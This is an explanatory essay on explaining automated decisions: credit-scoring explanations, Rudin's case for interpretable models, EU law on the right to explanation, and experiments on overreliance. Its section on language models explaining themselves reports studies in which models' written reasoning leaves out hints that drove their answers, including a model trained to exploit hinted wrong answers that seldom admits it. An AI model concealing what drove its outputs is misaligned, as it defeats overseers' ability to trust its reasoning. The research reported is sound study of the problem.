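Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in 2017 as a way to tell people about automated decisions without opening the black box. A program looks for the smallest change that gets the applicant over the line. If *x* is her application and *x*′ an altered copy, the program searches for the *x*′ that minimises

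*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

while still scoring at least 62. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is a measure of how much applicants typically differ on fact *k*. Dividing by it makes euros comparable with, say, years at the same address. If applicants' incomes typically differ from the median by €500, an extra €200 counts as a change of 0.4. The formula measures how unusual a change is, not how hard it would be for her. A program that ignores this difference may tell her to be ten years older.

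The counterfactual and the first Shapley calculation suggest different remedies. Arrears had the larger contribution (−20), so an applicant who takes the list as advice will pay them off first. She will then score 55, and the lender will refuse her again, although a rise of €200 a month would have been enough. Neither explanation is wrong. The Shapley values divide up the difference between her score and the average, while the counterfactual concerns the lender's cut-off, which the Shapley calculation doesn't use.

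Two counterfactuals can also involve different changes. If the lender accepted scores of 50 or more, an applicant could qualify either by earning more or by clearing her arrears. If she can't earn more but her sister would pay off the arrears, she needs to hear about the arrears. The lender should therefore list several changes, or ask her which facts she could realistically change.

Because the lender chooses which counterfactuals to send, it can leave out an embarrassing one. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, but doesn't tell her that it would have accepted her if she were a man. They also distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A model may use a fact that predicts repayment without causing it, so changing that fact may get her the loan without making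 her more able to repay it. The counterfactual also doesn't guarantee that she'll get a loan later, because the lender may change the model before she applies again.

### Similar past cases

The lender could instead write: "Of the 20 previous borrowers most similar to you, seven stopped repaying." This is easy to understand, but someone has to decide what counts as similar. Suppose she has missed one payment. She could be closer to a borrower who earned €1,700 and had missed one, or to a borrower who earned €1,800 and had missed two, depending on how the lender weighs €100 against a missed payment. With the 500-tree model, developers could count how many trees put two people at the same end value, which would at least base similarity on how the model groups people.

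Even so, the trees don't look up old borrowers when they score her, so the cases only illustrate the decision. The cases would be the reason for it only if the lender used a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts by averaging the outcomes of the most similar cases. The cases also leave out everyone the lender refused, and a detailed description of a past borrower may identify them.

Past cases are most useful for finding inconsistency. If the lender accepted someone in nearly identical circumstances last month, a rejected applicant has good reason to complain.

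| | What the applicant learns | What the developer learns | What the regulator learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretable model | Every fact that counted, and how | Strange rules, before anyone uses the model | Every decision the model can make |
| Shapley values | Which facts lowered her score, compared with a group the lender chose | Which inputs have suspiciously large effects | Which inputs matter most across thousands of applicants |
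| Counterfactual | A change that would have got her the loan | Whether trivial changes reverse decisions | Whether changing only a person's sex reverses the decision |
| Similar cases | How the lender treated people like her | Wrong records and gaps in the data | Whether similar people got different decisions |

A regulator needs to be careful with the test that changes only a person's sex. If the model doesn't take sex as an input, the change will never affect the decision, even if the model disadvantages women through other inputs such as part-time work.

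### Whether to use a black box at all

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks lenders, courts and hospitals shouldn't need most of these methods. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that black boxes are often unnecessary and explanations of them often unreliable.

Her argument about reliability concerns explanations that use a simpler second model to imitate the black box. If the second model always agreed with the black box, the lender could use it instead. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong about the black box's decision for one applicant in ten, and an applicant can't tell whether she is one of them. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. For example, a picture showing which part of an image a network used doesn't show what the network did with that part.

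Rudin also doubts that black boxes are more accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as income or previous convictions. Her team found three short rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that can use more than 130 facts. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to explain a black box trained on home-equity loans. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead, and it was about as accurate as the best black boxes. She suggests such results occur because, when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

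Interpretable models also make it easier to correct mistakes. A New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had an almost perfect record in prison, after COMPAS rated him high-risk. He found a wrong answer on his form but couldn't show how much it had affected his score, because the company kept its formula secret. Since the problem was secrecy rather than complexity, an interpretable model would have helped him only if the company had published it.

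Critics reply that Rudin's evidence comes mostly from data in tables. Her team has also built more readable networks for images, but nobody has an interpretable alternative to a large language model. Zachary Lipton pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) that a very deep tree or a formula with thousands of terms may be no easier to follow than a small neural network. A black box is also sometimes more accurate, and a hospital may value accuracy more than being able to read the model.

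Her argument that explanations must be wrong is also weaker against counterfactuals, because a counterfactual doesn't imitate the whole model. The lender can confirm that the statement is true by entering an income of €2,000 and seeing the score of 65. The counterfactual leaves out most of what the model does, but the applicant may not need to know that.

Rudin has the better case on credit decisions. Lenders have long used scorecards, applicants have a right to reasons, and her team's model did well on real loan data. She proposes that companies selling black-box models for high-stakes decisions should at least have to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. A lender can make that comparison before buying. If the black box is only half a percentage point more accurate, there seems to be little reason for applicants to accept a system that nobody can interpret.

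### Recent criticism of explainable AI

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further than Rudin in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They list four symptoms and nine underlying faults in the field of explaining black boxes, and conclude that reforming it may make matters worse. Their definitions include a version of Rudin's argument, that either a second model is unfaithful to the black box or nobody knows how faithful it is, because otherwise the black box would not be a black box. Like Rudin's version, this argument is stronger against models that imitate the black box than against single statements about it that anyone can check by running it.

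They also cite a review by Robert Hoffman and colleagues of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most gave shallow explanations and did not let users interact with them. Features that let the user and the system adapt to each other contributed most to people's understanding but were the least used.

Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of trying to make users trust it through explanations. They don't object to models that people can read, or to developers using explanation tools for debugging. Their proposal is good advice for a hospital choosing a system to read scans, but it does much less for an applicant who has been refused and needs to know what to dispute.

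Martens and colleagues are less pessimistic. They think explanations fail mostly because developers choose them without considering who will read them and why. A list of the 100 most important inputs might help a developer, but a refused applicant would learn more from being told that an extra $200 of income would have changed the decision. They also warn that a convincing explanation can make people trust a wrong output. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations improve decisions in practice.

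### When a language model explains itself

A lender might also ask a language model to decide the case and write the letter to the applicant. The letter will probably be clear and polite, and it may say that she was refused because of her arrears. But the model generates that sentence in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that the arrears affected the decision.

Such an account can be unfaithful for several reasons. Models learn from text in which people explain decisions, so they can produce the reasons a loan officer would usually give, regardless of what actually led to this refusal. The human raters who score answers during training can judge whether a reason sounds right, but not whether it was the real one. When training rewards only correct final answers, it does not directly reward the model for writing down everything that affected them. Much of the computation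 also takes place inside the model's layers and never appears in words.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That is a correct way to add, but it did not describe what the researchers had seen inside the network.

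People also invent reasons for what they do, and courts and employers still ask them to explain themselves. But a loan officer who gives a false reason can face questions or lose her job, while a model that gives an unfaithful explanation may give another just as unfaithful next time. Besold and Uckelman argue that an explanation need only be approximately true. That may be enough for a pupil learning addition, but not for someone contesting a decision, who may spend her effort disputing a reason that played no part in it.

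### Testing faithfulness

Researchers usually can't observe the true reason for a model's answer, so they create one. They ask the model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and select the cases in which the model switches to that answer. Since the hint was the only difference, it probably caused the switch. They check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. If 200 answers switch and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of them, the reasoning counts as faithful in 25% of those cases. Some answers would have changed anyway, and careful studies correct for that.

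Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models that write out their reasoning before answering. The multiple-choice questions included six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one answer, or a message that includes an answer obtained through unauthorised access. When the models used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39%. For the unauthorised-access hint, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

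Claude's unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than its faithful reasoning, so brevity alone doesn't explain what it left out. Its reasoning was also less faithful on a harder set of questions. The researchers then trained a model on tasks where it could earn points by choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The model learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most of these tasks its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Rewarding correct answers to difficult questions made reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

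A model can copy an answer from a hint without any written steps, so these numbers don't mean that three-quarters of what a model writes about its reasoning is false. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested models with more complicated clues. When models had to work through a clue in writing to use it, their reasoning almost always showed that they had done so. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithfulness without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A, and looked for models that gave the same answer to both and justified it each time. They found this pattern in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning.

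Written reasoning is most informative on problems that a model can't solve without it. The number of such problems is shrinking, because newer models can solve more without writing anything down. Loan decisions were probably never among them, since a model can read an application and be influenced by the applicant's name without writing a single step. In a similar test, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) asked language models to choose candidates for job interviews, and changed the names to suggest a different race or sex. In realistic settings, interview rates differed by up to 12%, and the models' reasoning showed no sign of the names' influence.

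Researchers can also edit the model's reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then let the model finish. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the part they changed. Models relied on their reasoning much more on some tasks than on others, and on most tasks larger models relied on it less.

A lender can run a simple version of such tests. Suppose the language model's refusal letter cites the applicant's arrears. The lender removes them from the application, leaves the rest unchanged, and runs both versions 100 times, because the outputs vary. If the model refuses her 90 times with the arrears and 88 times without them, they made little difference and the letter is misleading. If it refuses her 90 times with them and 20 times without, they clearly mattered, though something else may have mattered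 as well. The lender should also test changes to her name and age, which the letter didn't mention. It would be safer still to let a readable model make the decision and use the language model only to put the reasons into plain words, which a person can check against the readable model.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. They can also give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the right to information included a right to an explanation of the particular decision made about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that it does.

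The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, identified as CK in the judgment, a contract for €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Citing trade secrets, the agency told her little more than that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what information the agency had to give her.

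An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted her to get a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. The list would have been an explanation by similar cases, with the privacy problem that such explanations bring.

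The Court of Justice of the EU instead held that the company must explain, concisely and in a way that is easy to understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and a company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual, but the Court did not make counterfactuals compulsory. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

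The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal matter as well as a technical one. A lender that takes its reasons from an imperfect imitation of its model, or from a language model's account of itself, risks describing a procedure it didn't apply. Lawyers may still argue about how much simplification the Court would accept, since it also wants the explanation to be concise.

A counterfactual can also reveal a trade secret. Martens and colleagues class an explanation that discloses a bank's income threshold as harmful, but that threshold is exactly what a refused applicant would like to know. The Court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see, so neither side has automatic priority. The Court also held that EU law doesn't allow an Austrian rule that generally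 denied access in such cases.

The applicant's lender could meet most of these requirements in a short letter: "We used two facts about you, your monthly income of €1,800 and your arrears. They gave you 25 points, and we need at least 62 to lend. With an income of €2,000, you would have scored 65. Paying off your arrears alone would have raised your score to 55. If one of these facts is wrong, or you want a person to review the decision, please reply to this letter." A real model with 30 inputs would need a longer letter, and the lender would have to choose which changes to mention.

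This right covers only decisions that a computer makes alone, so a lender might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The Court made this harder in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask whoever uses certain high-risk systems for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's Annex III lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so an applicant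 refused by a fully automated system would normally use the GDPR.

It is not entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Those rules are in Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also describes the postponement as limited to Chapter III. On a literal reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

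However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the Annex III rules. The amended Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Someone refused in December 2026 would therefore probably find it hard to rely on Article 86, and the amendment doesn't resolve the conflict.

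*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, calls for EU guidelines on the article. It argues that "meaningful" should have the same sense as in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which is reasonable because both laws use the word for the same purpose. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons if they refuse. It expects explanations to help people discover biased data or poor testing, but that would take much more than the "main elements of the decision", which a lender could give accurately without revealing anything about how it tested the model.

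The GDPR may change soon. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would, among other things, rewrite the article on automated decisions and let companies refuse access requests they consider abusive. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on their own position, which they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Until those talks produce a new law, the applicant keeps the rights the Court described.

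## Testing whether an explanation helps

An explanation can be clear and faithful without helping anyone make a better decision. Suppose a hospital's scan-reading program reports a fracture and highlights the part of the X-ray that most affected its output. The hospital needs to know whether radiologists who see the highlighting catch more of the program's mistakes. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this kind of helpfulness utility and distinguishes it from faithfulness and from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people. Engineers can test faithfulness on the model alone, but testing utility takes an experiment with people.

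### What a trust questionnaire misses

The easiest experiment is to show people an explanation and ask them to rate how much they trust the system. If their ratings rise, they may have recognised a good system, or a tidy explanation may have impressed them. The ratings also don't show how people use the system's advice.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's advice, and half also saw which words had influenced it. People who saw the words were more likely to correct a wrong answer when the AI's advice was right. But average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the explanations and 4.40 with them, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected this change.

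*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports contradictory results on how trust scores relate to behaviour. The study covered 208 people who used AI to check facts. It reports that people who trusted the AI more also followed it more often overall (a correlation of 0.43), but that the correlation was negative within each of the three groups that made up the sample. These results can't both be right, because the groups had similar levels of trust and followed the AI about equally often. The paper's conclusions about trust are unreliable until the researchers find the error.

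### Recording the answer before and after

The test for notices described earlier counts how many right and wrong answers people accept. This works for people who know nothing about the subject, but a radiologist who "accepts" a correct report may have seen the fracture herself. Researchers therefore record her own answer, show her the AI's advice, and record her final answer. If her own answer and the advice are the same, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI, so Schemmer and colleagues leave those cases out. From the rest they calculate two measures:

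relative AI reliance = (times she switched to correct advice) / (times she was wrong at first and the AI was right)

relative self-reliance = (times she kept her correct answer) / (times she was right at first and the AI was wrong)

Both range from 0 to 1. A low score for relative AI reliance means underreliance, and a low score for relative self-reliance means overreliance.

Suppose a trainee doctor disagrees with a scan-reading program on 50 X-rays. The program is right on 40 of them, and she is right on the other 10. The table compares her with an equally skilled trainee who also sees the program's explanations.

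| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switches to correct advice | 28 of 40 (70%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Keeps a correct answer | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Correct final answers | 32 of 50 | 36 of 50 |

Explanations raised the trainee's number of correct answers from 32 to 36, which a vendor could truthfully advertise. But they also made her half as likely to reject bad advice, and she would have got 40 right by following the program every time.

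The gain also depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. If the program were right in 25 disagreements and the doctor in the other 25, the same percentages would give about 27.5 correct answers without explanations and 26.3 with them. In this example, explanations help only if the program is right in more than four disagreements for every three in which the doctor is right. An experienced radiologist is right more often than a trainee when she disagrees with the program, so the explanations that helped the trainee could make her less accurate.

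Ten cases are far too few to measure resistance to bad advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 40% to 20%, researchers need roughly 80 such cases in each group. If the doctor is right and the program wrong on one X-ray in 20, each group has to read about 1,600 X-rays.

Researchers usually avoid this by choosing cases where the AI is wrong unusually often. The program in the hotel experiment was right on 86% of reviews in general, but on only half of the 16 that each person saw. Someone who sees an error in every second case may become more alert than a radiologist who sees one a week.

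### What explanations did to decisions

In the hotel experiment, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39% with explanations. Relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people did not simply follow the AI more often, because that would also have made them worse at rejecting bad advice. Their experiment was too small to establish this, since the published statistics are compatible with anything from a ten-point fall in self-reliance to a five-point rise.

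Other experiments found clearer losses, and one found a gain. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that showed only important features. They also lowered relative self-reliance by 1% to 25% compared with no explanation, much as in the trainee's case. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found the opposite among 126 people classifying images. Explanations shown with confidence scores made them better at rejecting wrong advice but worse at accepting correct advice.

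Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in almost all the earlier studies that seemed to show explanations help, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. When the AI is that much better, even a meaningless explanation will raise people's scores if it makes them follow the AI's advice.

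Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer were right 88% of the time.

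On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Explanations prepared by a person did not help significantly more than the AI's own, so the poor quality of the AI's explanations was probably not the main problem. On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could recognise those mistakes without help, and so learned to be careful.

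Bansal and colleagues first adjusted the AI's confidence scores for the reviews to match how often it was right. Raw scores can be much less useful, as a later experiment with trivia players showed, so the review experiment alone isn't enough reason for developers to display confidence scores instead of explanations.

*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, that found no significant difference between decisions made with AI advice alone and those made with AI advice plus explanations. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. AI systems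 now outperform people at many more tasks than when researchers ran these experiments, so a hospital should always include the program's own accuracy in the comparison.

The average effect of explanations can be near zero even if they help with some tasks and do harm with others.

### Seeing the whole model

Rudin's recommendation to use models that people can read raises the same question, since people may be able to read a model and still not use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about an apartment. Some people saw how much each fact added to the price, and others saw only the result. Everyone saw the same apartments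 and predictions, so only the presentation could explain differences between the groups.

People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow the model significantly more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made them more accurate. For apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, the model's predictions were much too high, and people who could see the formula were less likely to correct them.

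The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the last experiment, they showed some people a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference almost disappeared. Developers can apply this result by programming a system to flag cases unlike those it learned from.

These experiments are not a strong argument against readable models in lending or parole. Rudin wants people to be able to find a faulty rule or dispute a wrong entry, and they may have days to do it, whereas the participants had to estimate one price after another. Still, a bank that gives its loan officers a readable scorecard should not assume they will notice when it fails.

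### Automation bias and thinking first

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong alert, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. Experience reduces the bias but does not remove it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

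*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that explanations often fail to prevent such mistakes because people don't analyse each one. This takes effort, so people act on a general impression of how competent the system is. The mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. If this is right, better explanations will do little unless people also have a reason to read them.

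The researchers tried cognitive forcing, a method from medicine that interrupts quick judgements, for example with a checklist or a pause. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by estimating the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. Some people saw this advice at once. The cognitive forcing groups had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

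Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction will therefore tend to pick one that lets more mistakes through.

The benefit was larger for people who enjoy mental effort, so a hospital can't expect the same improvement from all its staff. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a day would also spend 50 minutes waiting if each report took 30 seconds to appear. The hospital could ask for a first answer only on scans where a mistake would be serious, but it would have to identify those scans without relying on the program.

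Cognitive forcing also complicates the measurement of reliance. Researchers calculate relative AI reliance by asking people for their own answer first, which is also one of the methods Buçinca and colleagues used to change people's behaviour. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate a price before seeing the model, those who could see its formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first answer. Those 20 may therefore underestimate overreliance in workplaces where the advice is on the screen from the start.

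### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by it, and doubted that overreliance is just a bias. In five studies with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which exit a maze led to. The explanation was a path drawn through the maze.

In easy mazes, the path made no difference to overreliance, because people could find the exit about as quickly as they could check the path. In hard mazes, where finding the exit took much longer but checking whether the path crossed a wall was still quick, the explanations reduced overreliance. Explanations that were harder to check helped less. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more by being right.

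A simple calculation shows how this works. Checking is worth the effort if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* is the cost of a check that would catch the mistake. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* paid a fine of $5,000. If they had thought there was only a 1% chance that ChatGPT had invented a case, a check would still have been worth $50, and looking up a case usually costs less. If the chance is 0.1%, the check is worth only $5. People may therefore reasonably check less as systems improve, and more of the remaining mistakes will get through.

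An explanation can offset this by lowering *c*. A link to the court's decision lowers *c* because the lawyer can use it to check whether the decision exists and what it says. A paragraph on why the case supports his argument doesn't, because ChatGPT can write one just as easily for a case it has invented. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2024) reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either does alone, because most explanations don't let people verify the answer.

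Not everyone who overrelies on AI has considered whether checking is worth the effort. The radiologists who read the mammograms knew how much a wrong reading can matter, though no patient depended on their answers in the experiment. The two accounts also lead to different remedies. If people are acting out of habit, a hospital should interrupt them, and if they are saving effort, it should make checking easier, though it can do both.

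Experienced people can also benefit from explanations they can check. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) held trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. Each team gave its own answer first, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two systems. One team was asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. It answered nitrogen, but one of the systems answered carbon with 93% confidence. The system's explanation used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, and the team kept its own answer. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can check that the midpoint is element 7, nitrogen.

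Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. The builders of 16 systems designed the explanations, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so systems that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. Features that did not show whether an answer was right, such as quotations, also swayed players. When the players and the AI disagreed, the confidence scores were almost useless for deciding who was right.

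These players did not generally defer to the AI. By the researchers' count, they missed correct AI answers (3.9%) more often than they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one (1.7%). They were especially likely to reject a correct answer when the other AI system agreed with their own mistake.

### Longer answers, evidence and apparent agreement

Language models can produce an explanation of any length for any answer, so length is a poor sign of quality. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed 301 people a model's answers and asked how likely each was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Koch argues in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) that people take length and fluency as signs of expertise. Steyvers and colleagues partly remedied the problem by rewording the explanations to reflect how confident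 the model was, which helped people judge the answers more accurately.

Evidence about the subject should be easier to check than the model's account of its reasoning. In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each person eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, people saw the AI's verdict, how certain the AI was, and two documents they could click to open. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no real explanation. People then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

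Participants used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. They most often said they had based their decisions on the documents (68% of decisions), followed by the explanations (52%). Warren and colleagues conclude that evidence is central to how people judge an AI's output and that explanations need not cause overreliance when evidence is available.

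The experiment's design supports only part of this conclusion. Everyone could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved anyone's decisions. Participants also faced no penalty for choosing more research, whereas a journalist with a deadline would lose time. And the explanations seem to have replaced some checking. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. If a summary leaves out the sentence that contradicts the verdict, people who read only the summary will miss it.

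People are also more likely to look at evidence if it is easy to reach. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened links to outside sources only 10 to 28% of the time. But easy access doesn't guarantee that people will judge the evidence well. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

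In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested another kind of information, the separate judgements that go into a combined judgement. They asked 240 people who had experience buying used cars whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1, a language model, had judged each price from the photos, from the technical details, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined judgement, which was right for 75% of the cars. Some people also saw the two separate judgements, an explanation, or both.

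People who saw only the combined verdict judged 61.8% of the prices correctly, and people who saw everything judged 66.9% correctly. The extra information mainly made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They followed its correct verdicts more often (77% instead of 68%) but rejected its wrong ones less often (35% instead of 44%). Even the best group did worse than someone who always followed the AI, who would have got 75% right.

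When the AI's separate verdicts agreed, people rejected only 25% of its wrong verdicts if they could see the agreement, compared with 37.5% if they could not. But agreement was no sign that the AI was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right equally often whether its separate verdicts agreed or not. Goldman's warning about counting heads also applies here, since both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing the disagreement did not make people more careful.

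Explanations did somewhat better in this experiment. With them, people followed 75% of correct verdicts instead of 70%, and rejected 38% of wrong ones instead of 40%, a drop that could be chance. But the researchers found no sign that explanations helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. They suggest that the extra information was about the AI, not the car. Unlike a second verdict from the same model, a photo that shows rust next to the wheel gives a buyer something to check.

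### From paid participants to professionals

Most of this evidence comes from people who do short tasks online for a few pounds or dollars. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people, and that about 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. About a third used a simulated AI. Participants in the hotel experiment earned an extra 12 cents for each correct answer and had two practice reviews to get to know the AI.

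Professionals differ from these participants in ways that could make them better or worse at catching the AI's mistakes. They know more, so they can recognise some mistakes without help. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars were more likely to reject the AI's wrong verdicts. Professionals may also lose their licence or harm a patient if they are careless, which gives them a reason to check. But they use the same system for months, often under time pressure, and a long run of correct advice can make them stop checking, which a half-hour experiment can't measure.

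The best evidence from professionals comes from Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), who asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written case descriptions and X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinicians weren't treating patients, but the result gives hospitals little reason to expect highlighted X-rays to protect them from a faulty model.

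A hospital can test whether an explanation helps by using old X-rays for which later examinations have established the answer. It should randomly assign its radiologists to three groups, one working without the program, one seeing the program's report and confidence, and one seeing an explanation as well. It should then compare all three groups with the program alone. The X-rays should include enough of the program's real mistakes, and the radiologists should work at their normal speed.

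Some of the radiologists should give their own answer before they see the report, so that the hospital can calculate both measures of reliance. The rest should see the report from the start, as they would on an ordinary day. If this second group misses many more of the program's mistakes, the hospital has learned that asking for a first answer does more good than the explanation. The hospital should repeat the test after a few months, when the radiologists are used to the program.

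## Having a system audited

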